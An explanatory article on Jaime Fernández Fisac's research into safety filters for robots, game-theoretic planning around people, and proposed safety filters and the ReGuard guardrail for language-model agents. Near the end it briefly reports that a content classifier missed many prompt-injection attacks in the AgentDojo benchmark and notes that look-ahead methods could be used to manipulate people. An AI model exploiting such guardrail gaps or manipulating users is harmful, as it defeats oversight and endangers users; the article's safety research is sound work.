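# Jaime Fernández Fisac on safety filters and safe interaction between people and AI

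## Fisac's career and the safety filter for robots

Jaime Fernández Fisac is an engineer who studies how robots and AI systems can avoid causing harm when their models of the world are wrong. He is an assistant professor of electrical and computer engineering at Princeton University, where he runs the Safe Robotics Laboratory. He has an engineering degree from the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid, a master's in aeronautics from Cranfield University and a doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley. He then worked as a research scientist at Waymo, the driverless-car company, before joining Princeton in August 2020. His lab there built a miniature truck for experiments in the course ECE 346. In 2023 he and a former student founded Vault Robotics, a startup that develops delivery robots to work alongside human drivers. Fisac is an inaugural member of the International Association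 for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence (IASEAI) and program co-chair of its 2026 conference.

The Safe Robotics Lab holds that safety "means more than a low probability of failure". A driverless car can have an excellent accident record and still fail every time it meets one rare situation, and statistical tests may never reveal this. Fisac worries about the gap between any model and the real world. He said in Princeton Engineering's *To guarantee safety, these robots dance the bolero* that "it's going to show up at the least convenient time."

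### What a safety filter does

A safety filter supervises a robot's ordinary controller and overrides an action before failure becomes unavoidable. In their review *The Safety Filter* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), Hsu, Hu and Fisac brought many versions of the idea under one theory.

The designer first specifies a failure set, which contains the states the robot must never reach, such as a collision or a fall. A safety margin l(x) measures how far each state x is from the failure set and is negative once failure has occurred. A drone with a positive margin may still be flying at a wall too fast to turn away, so the safe set contains only the states from which some course of action can avoid failure for good. The safety value function V(x) is the smallest margin the system will ever reach from x if it does its best to stay safe, so a state belongs to the safe set when V(x) is zero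 or more.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 50 m ahead, and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s². Stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, so the car needs 400/10 = 40 m to stop. The safety margin is 50 m, but the safety value is 10 m, the gap that would remain if the car braked as hard as it could now. The car can hold its speed for another half second, which uses up those 10 m, and must then brake fully.

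If the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², the car needs 400/8 = 50 m to stop, which is the full distance to the obstacle. A filter that still uses 5 m/s² will let the car continue for half a second before braking, and the car will hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s.

The filter has three parts. A fallback policy pursues safety alone; here it brakes as hard as it can. When the task policy (the controller doing the useful work) proposes an action, a safety monitor checks whether the fallback policy could still prevent failure afterward. An intervention rule then lets the action through, modifies it or replaces it. If the car starts in a state from which braking can prevent failure, and every action the filter passes keeps that true, then braking is guaranteed to always be able to prevent failure, even if the car never uses it.

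This arrangement lets engineers design the task policy without considering safety and change it without redesigning the filter. But it is easy to build a filter that restricts the robot too much. A filter could keep the robot safe by never letting it move, and one with a weak fallback policy will constantly interrupt the task. The ideal filter uses the largest possible safe set and blocks only actions that would take the robot outside it.

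Hsu, Hu and Fisac also explain that a guarantee of this kind rules out a specified kind of failure within stated operational assumptions, such as a range of braking strength or a maximum gust of wind. This is their answer to the complaint that such guarantees promise an impossible "absolute safety". Anyone can dispute the stated assumptions, which is harder to do when only an accident rate is given.

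### Safety as a game against the worst case

School physics gives a formula for the safe set of a car on a straight road, but for most machines engineers have to compute the set, and the standard tool is Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. It treats safety as a zero-sum game. One player chooses the robot's actions u and tries to keep the robot out of the failure set. An imagined opponent chooses the disturbance d, which stands for wind, worn motors or modelling error, and tries to force the robot into it. A policy that keeps the robot safe under the worst disturbance within the bounds will also keep it safe under every milder one.

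The solution satisfies an equation that goes back to Rufus Isaacs, who worked on pursuit games at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s:

V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u, min over d, of V(next x) }

The worst safety margin from now on, V, is the smaller of the present margin and the worst future margin, assuming the robot picks its best action and the opponent its most damaging reply. To calculate V, a computer lays a grid over all possible states, sets V equal to the present safety margin at each point, and works backwards in time until the values stop changing.

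The grid makes the computation impractical for systems with many variables. The braking car has two state variables, distance and speed, and a hundred values of each make 10,000 grid points. A drone with three position and three velocity coordinates needs a trillion. Each additional variable multiplies the work by a hundred, and Hsu, Hu and Fisac put the practical limit at about six continuous variables.

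Much of Fisac's work at Berkeley extended this method. In 2015 he, Mo Chen, Claire Tomlin and Shankar Sastry adapted it to reach-avoid problems with targets and obstacles that change over time. In a reach-avoid problem, a system must reach a target without touching the failure set. With Chen and others he used reachability to let drones join and leave "air highways", where they fly in platoons, without colliding. FaSTrack plans a route with a simple model of the robot and solves a pursuit game in advance to bound how far the real robot can stray from that route. His work with David Fridovich-Keil on safe exploration produced a filter that restricts a robot less as it maps an unknown environment.

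### A quadrotor that checks its own model

The filter's safety guarantee holds only if disturbances stay within the assumed bounds, but setting those bounds too wide shrinks the safe set until the robot can hardly do anything. Fisac, Anayo Akametalu and colleagues (2017) addressed this in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* by having the robot estimate the disturbance while it operates. They built on earlier conference work, including *Reachability-based safe learning with Gaussian processes* (2014), which had Akametalu as first author. The journal version of the 2017 paper appeared in 2019.

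The robot starts with an approximate physical model. It compares its measured acceleration with the model's prediction and treats the difference as a sample of the disturbance at that state. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that infers a function from scattered, noisy samples, then estimates the disturbance at every state, with more uncertainty where the robot has little data. Around each estimate, the framework draws an interval that should contain the true disturbance with a chosen probability, 95% in the experiments that updated the model. The imagined opponent can choose any disturbance within these intervals. The computer then solves the Hamilton-Jacobi equation again to get a new safe set and fallback policy.

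That computation takes seconds or minutes, and the robot may encounter new conditions in the meantime, so the filter has a second trigger. After each measurement, the Gaussian process updates the probability that the disturbance at the current state still lies within the interval used in the last safety computation. If this probability falls below a threshold, the fallback policy takes over, even when the robot is well inside its computed safe set.

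The theory also includes a stronger check. Fisac and colleagues proved that the model's bounds need to hold only along one contour of V between the robot's current value and zero, because the robot would have to cross that contour before failing. But checking a whole contour means computing a joint probability over many states, and their numerical methods could handle about 25 points. The experiments used the local check, which requires less computation but guarantees only that, with the stated probability, the safety value will not fall at the robot's current state.

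The team tried the framework on quadrotors (small four-rotor helicopters) that were learning to follow a changing altitude between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 m. In the first flight they set every parameter of the learning controller to zero, so its first action in mid-air was to let the vehicle drop. At the edge of the safe set, the filter commanded full thrust and brought the quadrotor to a hover just above the floor. The filter then kept overriding the learning controller, which slowed the learning because flight under the fallback policy taught the algorithm little about its own commands. The quadrotor did not crash, and the learner managed to climb at about 40 seconds and was roughly following its reference path by 60 seconds.

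The second flight tested how the quadrotor updated its safe set. After ten seconds of data, it computed a new safe set that was too large. It soon measured disturbances close to the edge of the predicted interval, and the fallback policy took over several times to keep it away from the ground. With twenty seconds of data, the quadrotor computed a better safe set and went back to its task.

For the third flight, the team switched on a fan that the model didn't account for. Without the online check, the quadrotor hit the floor repeatedly. With the check, it detected the mismatch near the floor and stayed out of the airflow for the rest of the flight.

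The fan test is the most persuasive of the three because the assumptions had failed and the filter detected this in time. But the problem was small, since the safety model had only two state variables, altitude and vertical speed, and a separate onboard controller handled sideways motion. The local check also guarantees nothing about a flight as a whole, so the good outcome with the fan is an experimental result that no theorem guaranteed.

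### Replacing the grid with learning

A walking robot has dozens of state variables, and no grid will hold them. Reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error, can cope with systems of that size. But it normally maximises a sum of rewards over time, whereas safety depends on the single worst moment. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, fitted the two together with a discounted safety equation:

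V(x) = (1 − γ) l(x) + γ min{ l(x), max over u of V(next x) }

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 1 this is the earlier equation without the opponent.

The discount keeps the learning algorithm from getting stuck on a wrong guess. The algorithm starts with a guess for V and repeatedly replaces it with the right-hand side of the equation. At γ = 1, if the first guess marks every state as unsafe with a value below any possible margin, the minimum returns that same value everywhere and the guess never changes, even for a parked car. With γ below 1, each update mixes in some of the true margin. The gap between any two guesses then shrinks to at most γ times its previous size, a property called contraction, so all guesses converge to the same answer.

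*λ-Reachability* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, also interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability 1 − γ, the episode ends now and only the current margin counts. Seven years later, the equation is still a common starting point, both in that study and in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

Discounting does make the answer slightly too optimistic. Imagine a car without brakes that gets 10 m closer to a wall at each step, with margins of 25, 15, 5 and finally −5 m, where it stays. With γ = 0.9, the discounted values, worked backwards from the crash, are −5, −4, −2.1 and +0.6. The car therefore counts as safe three steps before the crash, even though it can't stop. With γ = 0.99, the value of that state is −4.4, which correctly marks it as unsafe, so γ has to end up close to 1. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator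 for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) makes a similar, more general criticism that some discounted methods gain contraction by changing what reachability means.

*Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) added a target that the robot has to reach without first touching the failure set, so the robot can no longer succeed by doing nothing. Discounting treats the episode as if it may stop at any moment, and stopping before the target counts as a failure, which makes the discounted solution pessimistic instead of optimistic. For every γ below 1, the robot can succeed from all the states that the solution marks as winnable, and the set of these states converges to the true set as γ approaches 1.

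A reach-avoid policy only has to keep a robot safe until it reaches its target, so the robot may fail afterward. In *Winning a Won Game* (2026), a four-legged robot using such a policy to jump a 25 cm gap often got across but then fell while landing or steadying itself. It succeeded significantly more often with a filter that also required safety after arrival.

The proof of pessimism applies only to the exact solution, which a neural network can only approximate. Hsu and colleagues measured how often their network's value predicted a safe arrival that the learned policy then failed to achieve. This false-success rate was 6.6% and 7.9% for two versions of a simulated car with a limited turning rate, and 20% for a simulated lunar lander with six state variables.

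The filter therefore loses its central guarantee when it uses a neural network. If V(x) is computed on a grid, a non-negative value means that a safe course of action exists, up to numerical error and within the operational assumptions. A network only estimates V(x), with no bound on the error in states unlike those in its training data. Hsu, Hu and Fisac write that filters which monitor safety with such networks "come with no guarantees".

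The 2021 paper by Hsu and colleagues already included a way to recover part of what was lost. Before each action, the filter simulates that action followed by the learned fallback policy, instead of relying on the network's number, and allows the action only if the simulated run ends well. This cut the car's false-success rate to zero, which the method guarantees by construction as long as the simulator is accurate.

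### Training against an adversary

Simulators of legged robots are not that accurate, and people push robots. ISAACS, which Kai-Chieh Hsu, Duy Nguyen and Fisac published in 2023, therefore brings back the imagined opponent as a second neural network. One network controls the robot and learns to keep the safety margin positive. The other learns to make the robot fail by choosing disturbances within fixed limits. They train together, so the controller keeps facing the disturbances that currently work best against it.

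In operation, a filter can simulate the fallback policy and compute every state that bounded disturbances could lead to. If none of these states is a failure, and all of them end in a region already known to be safe, the safety guarantee holds again. This makes the filter more cautious, because the computed sets tend to be larger than necessary. In one demonstration by Hsu, Hu and Fisac, the ISAACS policy keeps a four-legged robot on its feet when a person kicks it.

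The gameplay filter, which Nguyen, Hsu, Fisac and colleagues presented in 2024, replaces those sets with a single simulated game. Before each action, it simulates the robot taking the task policy's proposed action and then following the fallback policy against the trained adversary. If the robot falls in the simulation, the fallback policy takes over immediately. The team ran the filter on two kinds of four-legged robot, using a model with 36 state variables, far too many to compute on a grid. The filter held up better than the alternatives when people tugged at the robots and when the robots walked over terrain that the training had not modelled. Its weakness is that it cannot account for a damaging sequence of pushes that the adversary never discovered in training.

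Training of this kind may also fail to converge, because each network keeps adjusting to the other and the two can cycle indefinitely. *MAGICS* (2024) presents a training method with a proof of local convergence. If the networks start close enough to a certain kind of equilibrium, they will reach it, and at that point no player can gain from a small change in its own parameters after accounting for the others' responses. In hardware tests on a four-legged robot, the resulting policies outperformed those from ISAACS. The theorem is about training, so it does not rule out a better attack far from the equilibrium or certify any particular state as safe. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) has since used MAGICS to train filters for a competitive two-robot game with 62 observed variables, and calls the result a "scalable approximation" to the Hamilton-Jacobi analysis.

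Sim-to-Lab-to-Real, which Hsu, Allen Ren and colleagues published in 2022, provides a statistical guarantee. The robot learns in simulation, practises under a safety filter in a more realistic "lab" stage, and then goes into real indoor spaces. A PAC-Bayes bound (PAC means "probably approximately correct") uses the results from a sample of training environments to set a minimum for the expected rate of safe success in new ones. The bound holds with high probability if the new environments come from the same distribution as the sample. This is a real guarantee for a neural policy, but it is an average over many buildings, so it comes close to the "low probability of failure" that the laboratory considers insufficient. It does not guarantee safety in any particular building, or in kinds of building missing from the sample.

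## Planning around people as players in a game

A safety filter can always assume the worst possible wind, because even the worst gust has modest effects. It is harder to assume the worst of people. A pedestrian could step in front of a car at any moment, and a car that guarded against every such step would hardly move. But a car that relies on a prediction, such as that the pedestrian will keep walking straight, may hit someone if the prediction is wrong. In much of his work since 2016, Fisac has looked for a middle ground between guarding against everything and trusting a prediction, often by treating the person as a player who has goals and reacts to the robot.

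### Noticing when a prediction is failing

Many robots predict people's actions with a formula from cognitive science. It assumes that a person picks an action u with probability proportional to exp(β Q(u)), where Q(u) scores how well the action serves the person's presumed goal. If that goal is to reach the door, a step towards the door scores higher than a step to the side. The number β sets how strongly the scores affect the choice. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and at a very large β the person almost always takes the highest-scoring one.

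In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) treat β as a measure of how far the robot should trust its model of the person, rather than the usual measure of how rational the person is. Someone who walks around a coffee spill is behaving sensibly, and the robot mispredicts their path only because its model doesn't include the spill. The robot keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule after every step the person takes.

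Suppose a person has two possible actions whose scores differ by 1, and the robot considers only two values of β, 0.1 and 3, with equal probability. The better-scoring action has a probability of 0.525 if β = 0.1 and 0.953 if β = 3, so the robot predicts it with the average probability, 0.74. If the person takes the other action, which had a probability of 0.475 under β = 0.1 but only 0.047 under β = 3, the weight on β = 0.1 rises from 0.5 to about 0.91. The predicted probability of the better-scoring action next time then falls to 0.56. If the person had taken the better-scoring action instead, that probability would have risen only to 0.80, so in this example the robot's confidence in the person falls more after an unexpected action than it rises after an expected one.

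A low β spreads the person's predicted positions over a wider area, so the robot keeps further away. The planner combines these predictions with FaSTrack's bound on how far the robot can stray from its route, and rejects any point on the route where the chance of a collision exceeds 1%. This limit applies to each moment separately, so the chance of a collision somewhere along the route can be higher. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this approximation is optimistic and rely on constant replanning to detect a growing risk.

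The team recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them in simulations with a quadrotor crossing the same room. The recorded walkers could not react to the quadrotor, which matched the model's assumption that people ignore the robot. When people walked straight to a goal known to the robot, an adaptive β performed about as well as a β fixed at 0.05 or 10. When they walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the robot's map, the adaptive quadrotor almost always kept a safe distance and arrived sooner, while both fixed settings brought it closer to the person. When people headed for an unknown goal, the distances were similar but the adaptive quadrotor was several seconds faster. The team also flew a real quadrotor around a walking person.

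*A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance* (Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues, 2018, for ICRA 2019) extended the method to several robots and people. The robots plan in a fixed order of priority, and each avoids the routes of those ahead of it. To save computation, the model predicts each person separately and ignores how people react to one another. In a test with two quadrotors, two volunteers had to walk around each other. The predictions became less certain, so the quadrotors gave the volunteers more room, which made up for the model's failure to account for their reactions to each other. In a simulation of part of the Berkeley campus, five robots all reached their goals among ten pedestrians. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) runs the inference on accelerated hardware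 to make such predictions faster.

### Drivers who react to each other

A driver who wants to merge has to consider how others will react. A car that treats every other car's predicted path as fixed may find no gap and wait indefinitely, which roboticists call the "frozen robot" problem. Some earlier planners instead assumed that the human driver knows the car's plan and will adapt to it, which can make the car aggressive.

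*Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) models driving as a game in which each driver influences the other. Both drivers want to make progress and avoid a crash, unlike the players in the zero-sum safety game, who have opposite aims. The full game has eight state variables, which makes it very hard to solve, so the team split the problem into two levels.

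A coarse game covers the next five seconds in half-second steps and tracks only three or four variables, such as the gap between the cars and their difference in speed. At each step the car chooses an action and the human responds, usually but not always well. Solving the game gives every situation a value, an estimate of how well things will turn out for the car from there. A detailed planner then uses a realistic model of the car to choose the steering and acceleration for the next half second, taking into account the value of the situation the car would end up in. Chess programs do something similar when they calculate a few moves ahead and then evaluate the position.

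In simulations, the detailed planner on its own merged slowly when it started ahead of the human driver, and never got in front of her when it started behind. With the value from the coarse game, the car merged quickly and overtook successfully. In one version, it drove up behind the human driver to press her to change lanes, and planned to go around her if she stayed put. The detailed planner still failed to overtake when the team had it plan two seconds ahead. It assumed that the human knew its plan, so it kept predicting that a slow driver in front would speed up, and then had to brake hard.

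Most people would not want a driverless car to tailgate them. Fisac and colleagues write that a game-theoretic planner need not be aggressive, because the designer sets its objective and can penalise the car for forcing others into abrupt manoeuvres. The car's behaviour also depends on trust in the model, and it overtook with β at 1 but stayed behind with β below 0.3. A more serious limitation is that the human driver was also simulated, so the tests are weak evidence of how real drivers would respond to such pressure.

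In the coarse game the car moves first and the human responds. With many robots, the order of play affects how well each one does. *Who Plays First?* (2024) presents an algorithm that finds the order with the best combined outcome, and tests it on air traffic control, quadrotor formations and delivery trucks. Players who haven't decided what they want to do can also end up in deadlock. *Emergent Coordination through Game-Induced Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics* (2023), by Hu, Nakamura and colleagues with the Princeton engineer Naomi Leonard, uses a mathematical model of how opinions form to break these deadlocks, and demonstrates it at a simulated toll station.

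### Reading each other's intentions

When a person and a robot work together, each does better by knowing what the other will do next. In *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016) had 196 people work online with virtual robots to complete tasks on a screen. One robot replanned only after the person had reached a task. Another inferred the person's next task from the movement of their avatar and replanned straight away. Its inference was wrong about 27% of the time, but its teams still finished each round an average of 0.47 seconds sooner than the first robot's, and participants rated it 0.91 points higher on a seven-point scale. A third robot, which always knew the person's next task, saved 0.69 seconds. The robots also planned as if the person would make the best possible choices from then on. Liu and colleagues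 think this unrealistic assumption did little harm because the robot quickly replanned when the person did something else.

In *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018) reversed the roles, so that the person has to predict the robot. They call a plan t-predictable if an observer who knows the overall goal and has seen the first t actions can infer the rest. Their planner searches for the plan that makes a correct inference most likely. It models the observer with the same exponential formula as before, in which shorter routes score higher.

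Suppose a robot has to visit several targets, and after its first stop there are two short ways to finish. If their lengths differ by 0.5 and β is 1, the observer gives the shorter one a probability of 0.62. A different first stop might leave two routes that differ by 3, which raises the probability to 0.95. The robot may therefore accept a longer route overall to make the rest of it easier to predict.

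In an online experiment with 200 participants, the model's predicted success rates correlated at 0.87 with people's actual success at guessing the routes. People generally guessed best when the robot had planned for the number of moves they got to see. But a robot that planned for two visible moves often began strangely, and one participant who saw fewer moves wanted to "beat this robot against a wall". In a second experiment, 14 people steered a small robot that had to reach certain targets before an autonomous robot did. They succeeded more often when the autonomous robot's first move revealed its route, and 12 of the 14 preferred working with the robot that did this.

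### Putting learning inside the safety game

Any prediction can fail, so a car still needs a safety filter. But the filter's emergency manoeuvres are uncomfortable and slow the car down, and a planner that doesn't account for the filter will trigger them more often than necessary. *SHARP* (Hu, Nakamura and Fisac, 2021) includes the filter in the planner's forecasts. If a distracted driver might drift across and trigger hard braking, the planner weighs that braking against leaving more room. In simulations with recorded human driving from a Waymo dataset, SHARP improved performance by at least 16% on average over a planner that made the same predictions but didn't account for the filter. The filter still checks every action, so its guarantee stays the same.

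A car can also act to find out what someone intends, for example by edging towards a lane to see whether the other driver makes room. Engineers call this dual control, because one action both moves the car and gathers information. Some earlier methods gave the car a reward for gathering information, whose size the designer had to choose. The planner in Hu and Fisac's *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) doesn't use this reward. It predicts how its beliefs would change after each likely response, so it tests the other driver only when what it learns should improve the rest of the drive. In simulated driving it outperformed a leading alternative.

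Both methods improve the planner but leave the filter as cautious as before. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) changes the game that the filter is based on. Safety methods for robots around people usually assume that the robot will learn nothing more about the person. In the paper's main example, a car approaches someone crossing the road who may be on foot or on a Segway. A pedestrian can cross at up to 2 m/s in either direction, and a Segway rider at up to 8 m/s in one direction. A car that guards against both has to allow for all these movements throughout the encounter, even if the person is obviously walking.

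The Deception Game adds the car's beliefs to the state x, making it a pair (x, b), where b contains the probability the car assigns to each type of person. Every move by the person can change both x and b. The imagined opponent may use only actions that fit a type whose current probability is high enough, with a threshold of 20% in one test. If a type falls below the threshold, the car stops guarding against it until its probability recovers, and the safety analysis accounts for this possible recovery.

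An opponent who wants a crash therefore has a reason to deceive the car by keeping it unsure whether they are on foot or on a Segway, and the car has a reason to make them reveal which. In one simulated run, the person alternated between pedestrian and Segway movements. The car turned left, the person's response showed that they were on foot, and the car then passed safely in front of them.

The team solved a version with five state variables on a grid. In 1,000 simulated crossings where the person behaved as assumed, the Deception Game policy never failed and took 4.73 seconds on average. A policy that guarded against every type also never failed but took 6.27 seconds. One that relied on the most likely type took 4.49 seconds but failed in 11% of runs.

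A version with 18 variables also included nine possible destinations for the person. It was too large for a grid, so Hu and colleagues trained the policies with the adversarial method from ISAACS, which gives no formal guarantee. They measured these failure rates over 1,000 runs:

| Simulated person | Policy that trusts the likeliest type | Policy that guards against every type | Deception Game |
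|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary that keeps to the assumption | 40.7% | 22.3% | 5.7% |
| Adversary that breaks the assumption | 62.5% | 8.1% | 36.4% |
| Roughly rational person walking to a goal | 10.3% | 5.2% | 0.5% |

The policy that guarded against every type failed or ran out of time in more than 80% of runs against these two adversaries and in 54.5% of runs with the roughly rational person.

In *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception*, Zhang and Fisac (2021) had already used future information in a similar way for road users hidden from view. Their game accounts for the car's ability to react as soon as someone appears, so the car can be less cautious at blind corners and still have a worst-case guarantee.

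### A filter for a human driver

A safety filter can also supervise a person, whose driving then takes the place of the task policy. A conventional filter leaves the driver alone until the last moment and then takes over completely, which can be startling. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, designed one that steps in earlier and more gently. It chooses the action u closest to the driver's own that satisfies

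Q(x, u) ≥ γ V(x)

V(x) is the safety value. Q, which had a different meaning earlier, is now the safety value if the car takes action u and then does its best to stay safe. The designer sets γ, a fraction below 1. If γ is 0.9 and the safety value is 10 m, the next action must keep it at 9 m or more. The driver can still reach the limit, but only gradually. A neural network learned Q by driving in the racing simulator Assetto Corsa, so the filter's safety is supported by test results rather than a proof.

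Eighty-three volunteers drove the Silverstone circuit in the simulator, using a steering wheel and pedals, against one computer-controlled opponent. The new filter assisted 29 of them, a last-moment filter using the same network assisted another 29, and 25 had no assistance. Everyone drove unaided for five minutes, then for ten minutes under their group's condition, then unaided for another five. The team told all of them only that they might receive help in the middle session.

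The new filter brought failures close to zero, significantly below the unassisted group, but the two filters did not differ significantly in safety. The new filter was active for 30.3% of the session, compared with 19.7% for the last-moment filter, but its average correction was 40% smaller. Drivers using the new filter felt more in control than those using the last-moment filter and were more satisfied than either of the other groups. Unassisted drivers reported the strongest sense of control, but it was not significantly stronger than that of drivers using the new filter. With fewer than 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a small loss in the sense of control. Oh and colleagues warn that drivers may come to rely on the filter and fail to improve their own skills.

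Most of the safety gain came from keeping cars on the track. Collisions did not fall significantly, probably in part because the team did not train the filter against a hostile opponent. An opponent willing to swerve into the car could always cause a crash, so a filter that guarded against this would never let anyone overtake.

### When people break the assumptions

The guarantees in this work hold only while people stay within stated limits. When the simulated adversary broke the Deception Game's assumption, the failure rate rose from 5.7% to 36.4% in the large version of the game. In the small version, which the team had solved to high accuracy, it rose from zero to 3.3%, so imperfect training cannot fully explain the increase. Wider limits would help, but the policy that guarded against every type seldom finished its task, and the racing filter would have ruled out racing if its limits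 had been wider.

One reply, in keeping with Fisac's view of safety guarantees, is that a guarantee should let investigators identify which assumption was broken when a failure occurs. Oh and colleagues describe a filter's operating conditions as a "social contract" between the operator, the public and policymakers. Suppose a car's filter assumes that pedestrians move no faster than 2 m/s, and the car hits someone who ran into the road at 4 m/s. Investigators can trace the crash to that assumption, and the public can demand a higher assumed speed. If the person was walking at 1.5 m/s, the fault lies elsewhere, perhaps in the filter or the sensors.

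This reply works well for walking speed, which a camera can record, but less well for the Deception Game, whose main assumption concerns the car's own beliefs. A pedestrian cannot know which types the car currently rates as unlikely, and an investigator would need the car's internal records to find out. Poor inference by the car may also cause a breach, even if the person did nothing unusual. Hu and colleagues suggest that designers could set the threshold by testing the car's predictions on a large dataset, which would at least tie the assumption to how people behave.

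## Safety filters for language-model agents

The safety of a chatbot's advice can depend on what the user does next, just as the safety of a car's next move can depend on what a pedestrian does. In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) proposed safety filters for AI systems that interact with people in this way. Andrea Bajcsy, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had already worked with Fisac on pedestrian prediction and the Deception Game.

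Bajcsy and Fisac give the example of a child who asks a chatbot for help preparing food. The chatbot suggests heating it in a bowl in the microwave, and the child picks a metal bowl, which can spark and start a fire. A filter that looks for offensive or dangerous text would not flag this advice. They argue that developers can't judge safety one output at a time. The AI's outputs affect what the person does, and the person's responses affect what the AI does next, so the analysis has to cover the whole loop. A safety filter would predict the danger and have the chatbot specify a microwave-safe bowl from the start.

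### Values and needs

Bajcsy and Fisac distinguish a person's values from their needs. The AI should optimise for values, such as a user's taste in recipes, and can trade them off against each other. Needs, such as avoiding injury or financial ruin, are constraints it must never violate. They define safety as meeting these needs at all times, so the failure set contains every situation in which a need is unmet.

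An AI could learn about needs in four ways:

| | Someone states the need | The AI infers the need |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone shares it | Factory rules: designers forbid certain kinds of harmful output | Common sense: the AI knows that people must not be electrocuted |
| It is personal | Direct feedback: a user reports a severe allergy | Need reading: the AI notices that a topic distresses a user who has never explained why |

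Their evidence for common sense is an anecdote. They showed GPT-4 a conversation in which an AI helped a child make microwave popcorn, and asked whether the user might have come to harm. GPT-4 answered that the bowl might not be microwave-safe. But answering a direct question about a finished conversation is easier than foreseeing the danger while giving the advice.

### A safety game in the AI's latent state

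A robot's filter tracks physical quantities such as speed and distance. A conversation has no such short list, so Bajcsy and Fisac use the AI's latent state z, for example a language model's internal encoding of the conversation so far. It changes after every exchange:

next z = f(z, a, h, o)

Here a is the AI's output, h is the person's action and o is whatever else the AI observes. The inferred failure set contains every z in which the AI judges that a need may have gone unmet, and the safety margin l(z) is negative there. The action h must come from H(z), the set of actions the AI considers plausible in that situation. The designer can make H(z) wide enough to include anything a person could do, or narrow it to exclude reckless behaviour.

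The AI then plays the familiar zero-sum safety game against an imagined person who picks the most damaging action in H(z):

V(z) = min{ l(z), max over a, min over h, of the average over o of V(next z) }

The human-AI safety filter has the same three parts as a robot's. Under the theorem, if the monitor classifies the starting state as safe under the fallback policy, the filter will keep z out of the inferred failure set forever, for any task policy and any human behaviour within H(z).

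### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns failures the AI can recognise. Bajcsy and Fisac also define a true failure set, which depends on the state of the world and of the person, but the AI can't observe this directly. Their example is a chatbot that produces a racist microaggression and doesn't notice its effect on the user. The remark harms the user, but z never entered the inferred failure set, so the theorem's conclusion still holds. A designer can widen the inferred set to include more doubtful cases, but the filter will then interfere more often.

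H(z) raises a similar problem. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest that it could exclude people who knowingly harm themselves, and that designers could build it by asking a language model for possible human responses. With such a bound, the microwave advice might count as safe if it came with a warning about metal, even though a child may ignore the warning. The language model's sample of responses may also miss a rare one that leads to harm.

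The theorem assumes an accurate safety monitor, but the equation for V(z) doesn't always provide one. Suppose an AI pays a bill and then checks the user's bank balance, which must not fall below a set limit. With 95% probability the balance will be $100 above the limit, and with 5% probability a double payment will leave it $500 below. The average margin is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 500 = $70, so a monitor using this equation would allow the payment despite the 5% chance of failure. The theorem still holds, but Bajcsy and Fisac also describe a "perfect" filter whose monitor uses this equation, and that filter can't guarantee safety at every future moment if observations are random.

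One fix is to replace the average with the worst possible observation, which makes the filter more cautious. Fisac's later work with robots is stricter. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) count an action as safe only if every possible next state is in the safe set. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* averages over next states in its safety equation, but its claim about all future time depends on actions that keep the system in the safe set with probability 1, and on an extra assumption that the learned values clearly mark unsafe actions as unsafe.

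Bajcsy and Fisac concede that learned models will probably limit designers to statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, so rare catastrophes will remain possible. They also warn that someone could use the same look-ahead methods to manipulate people. They are still cautiously optimistic, partly because a filter has to account for every plausible response but doesn't need to predict which is most likely, so its predictions are less useful for manipulation. They expect safety to improve with capability, since a better model should recognise more hazards and predict people better.

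### ReGuard

In *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025), Pandya, Bland and colleagues turned part of this proposal into a working guardrail. Bajcsy and Fisac jointly supervised the project, which the team presented at the 2026 IASEAI conference. Most guardrails block an AI's output if they classify it as unsafe. But if an AI is steering a car towards an obstacle and a guardrail blocks its output, the car keeps moving and may crash.

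Text classifiers can also miss harmful actions. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3, a widely available content classifier, flagged 85% of violations in a curated set but only 54% of the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of attempts to hijack AI agents with planted instructions. The classifier's false-alarm rate was about the same on both.

Pandya and colleagues' guardrail, ReGuard, is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an open model with about one billion parameters. It reads a text description of the situation, such as a car's heading and distance from obstacles, or the contents of a shopping page. A language model normally scores each possible next token (a word or part of a word) by how likely it is. ReGuard is trained to make these scores estimate safety values instead. If the answer "C" means "steer left", the score for "C" estimates the safety value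 of steering left now.

The same scores therefore provide both the monitor and the fallback policy. Suppose the scores are −0.4 for steering right, −0.1 for going straight and 0.3 for steering left. If the task policy proposes going straight, the negative score triggers the filter, which steers left instead.

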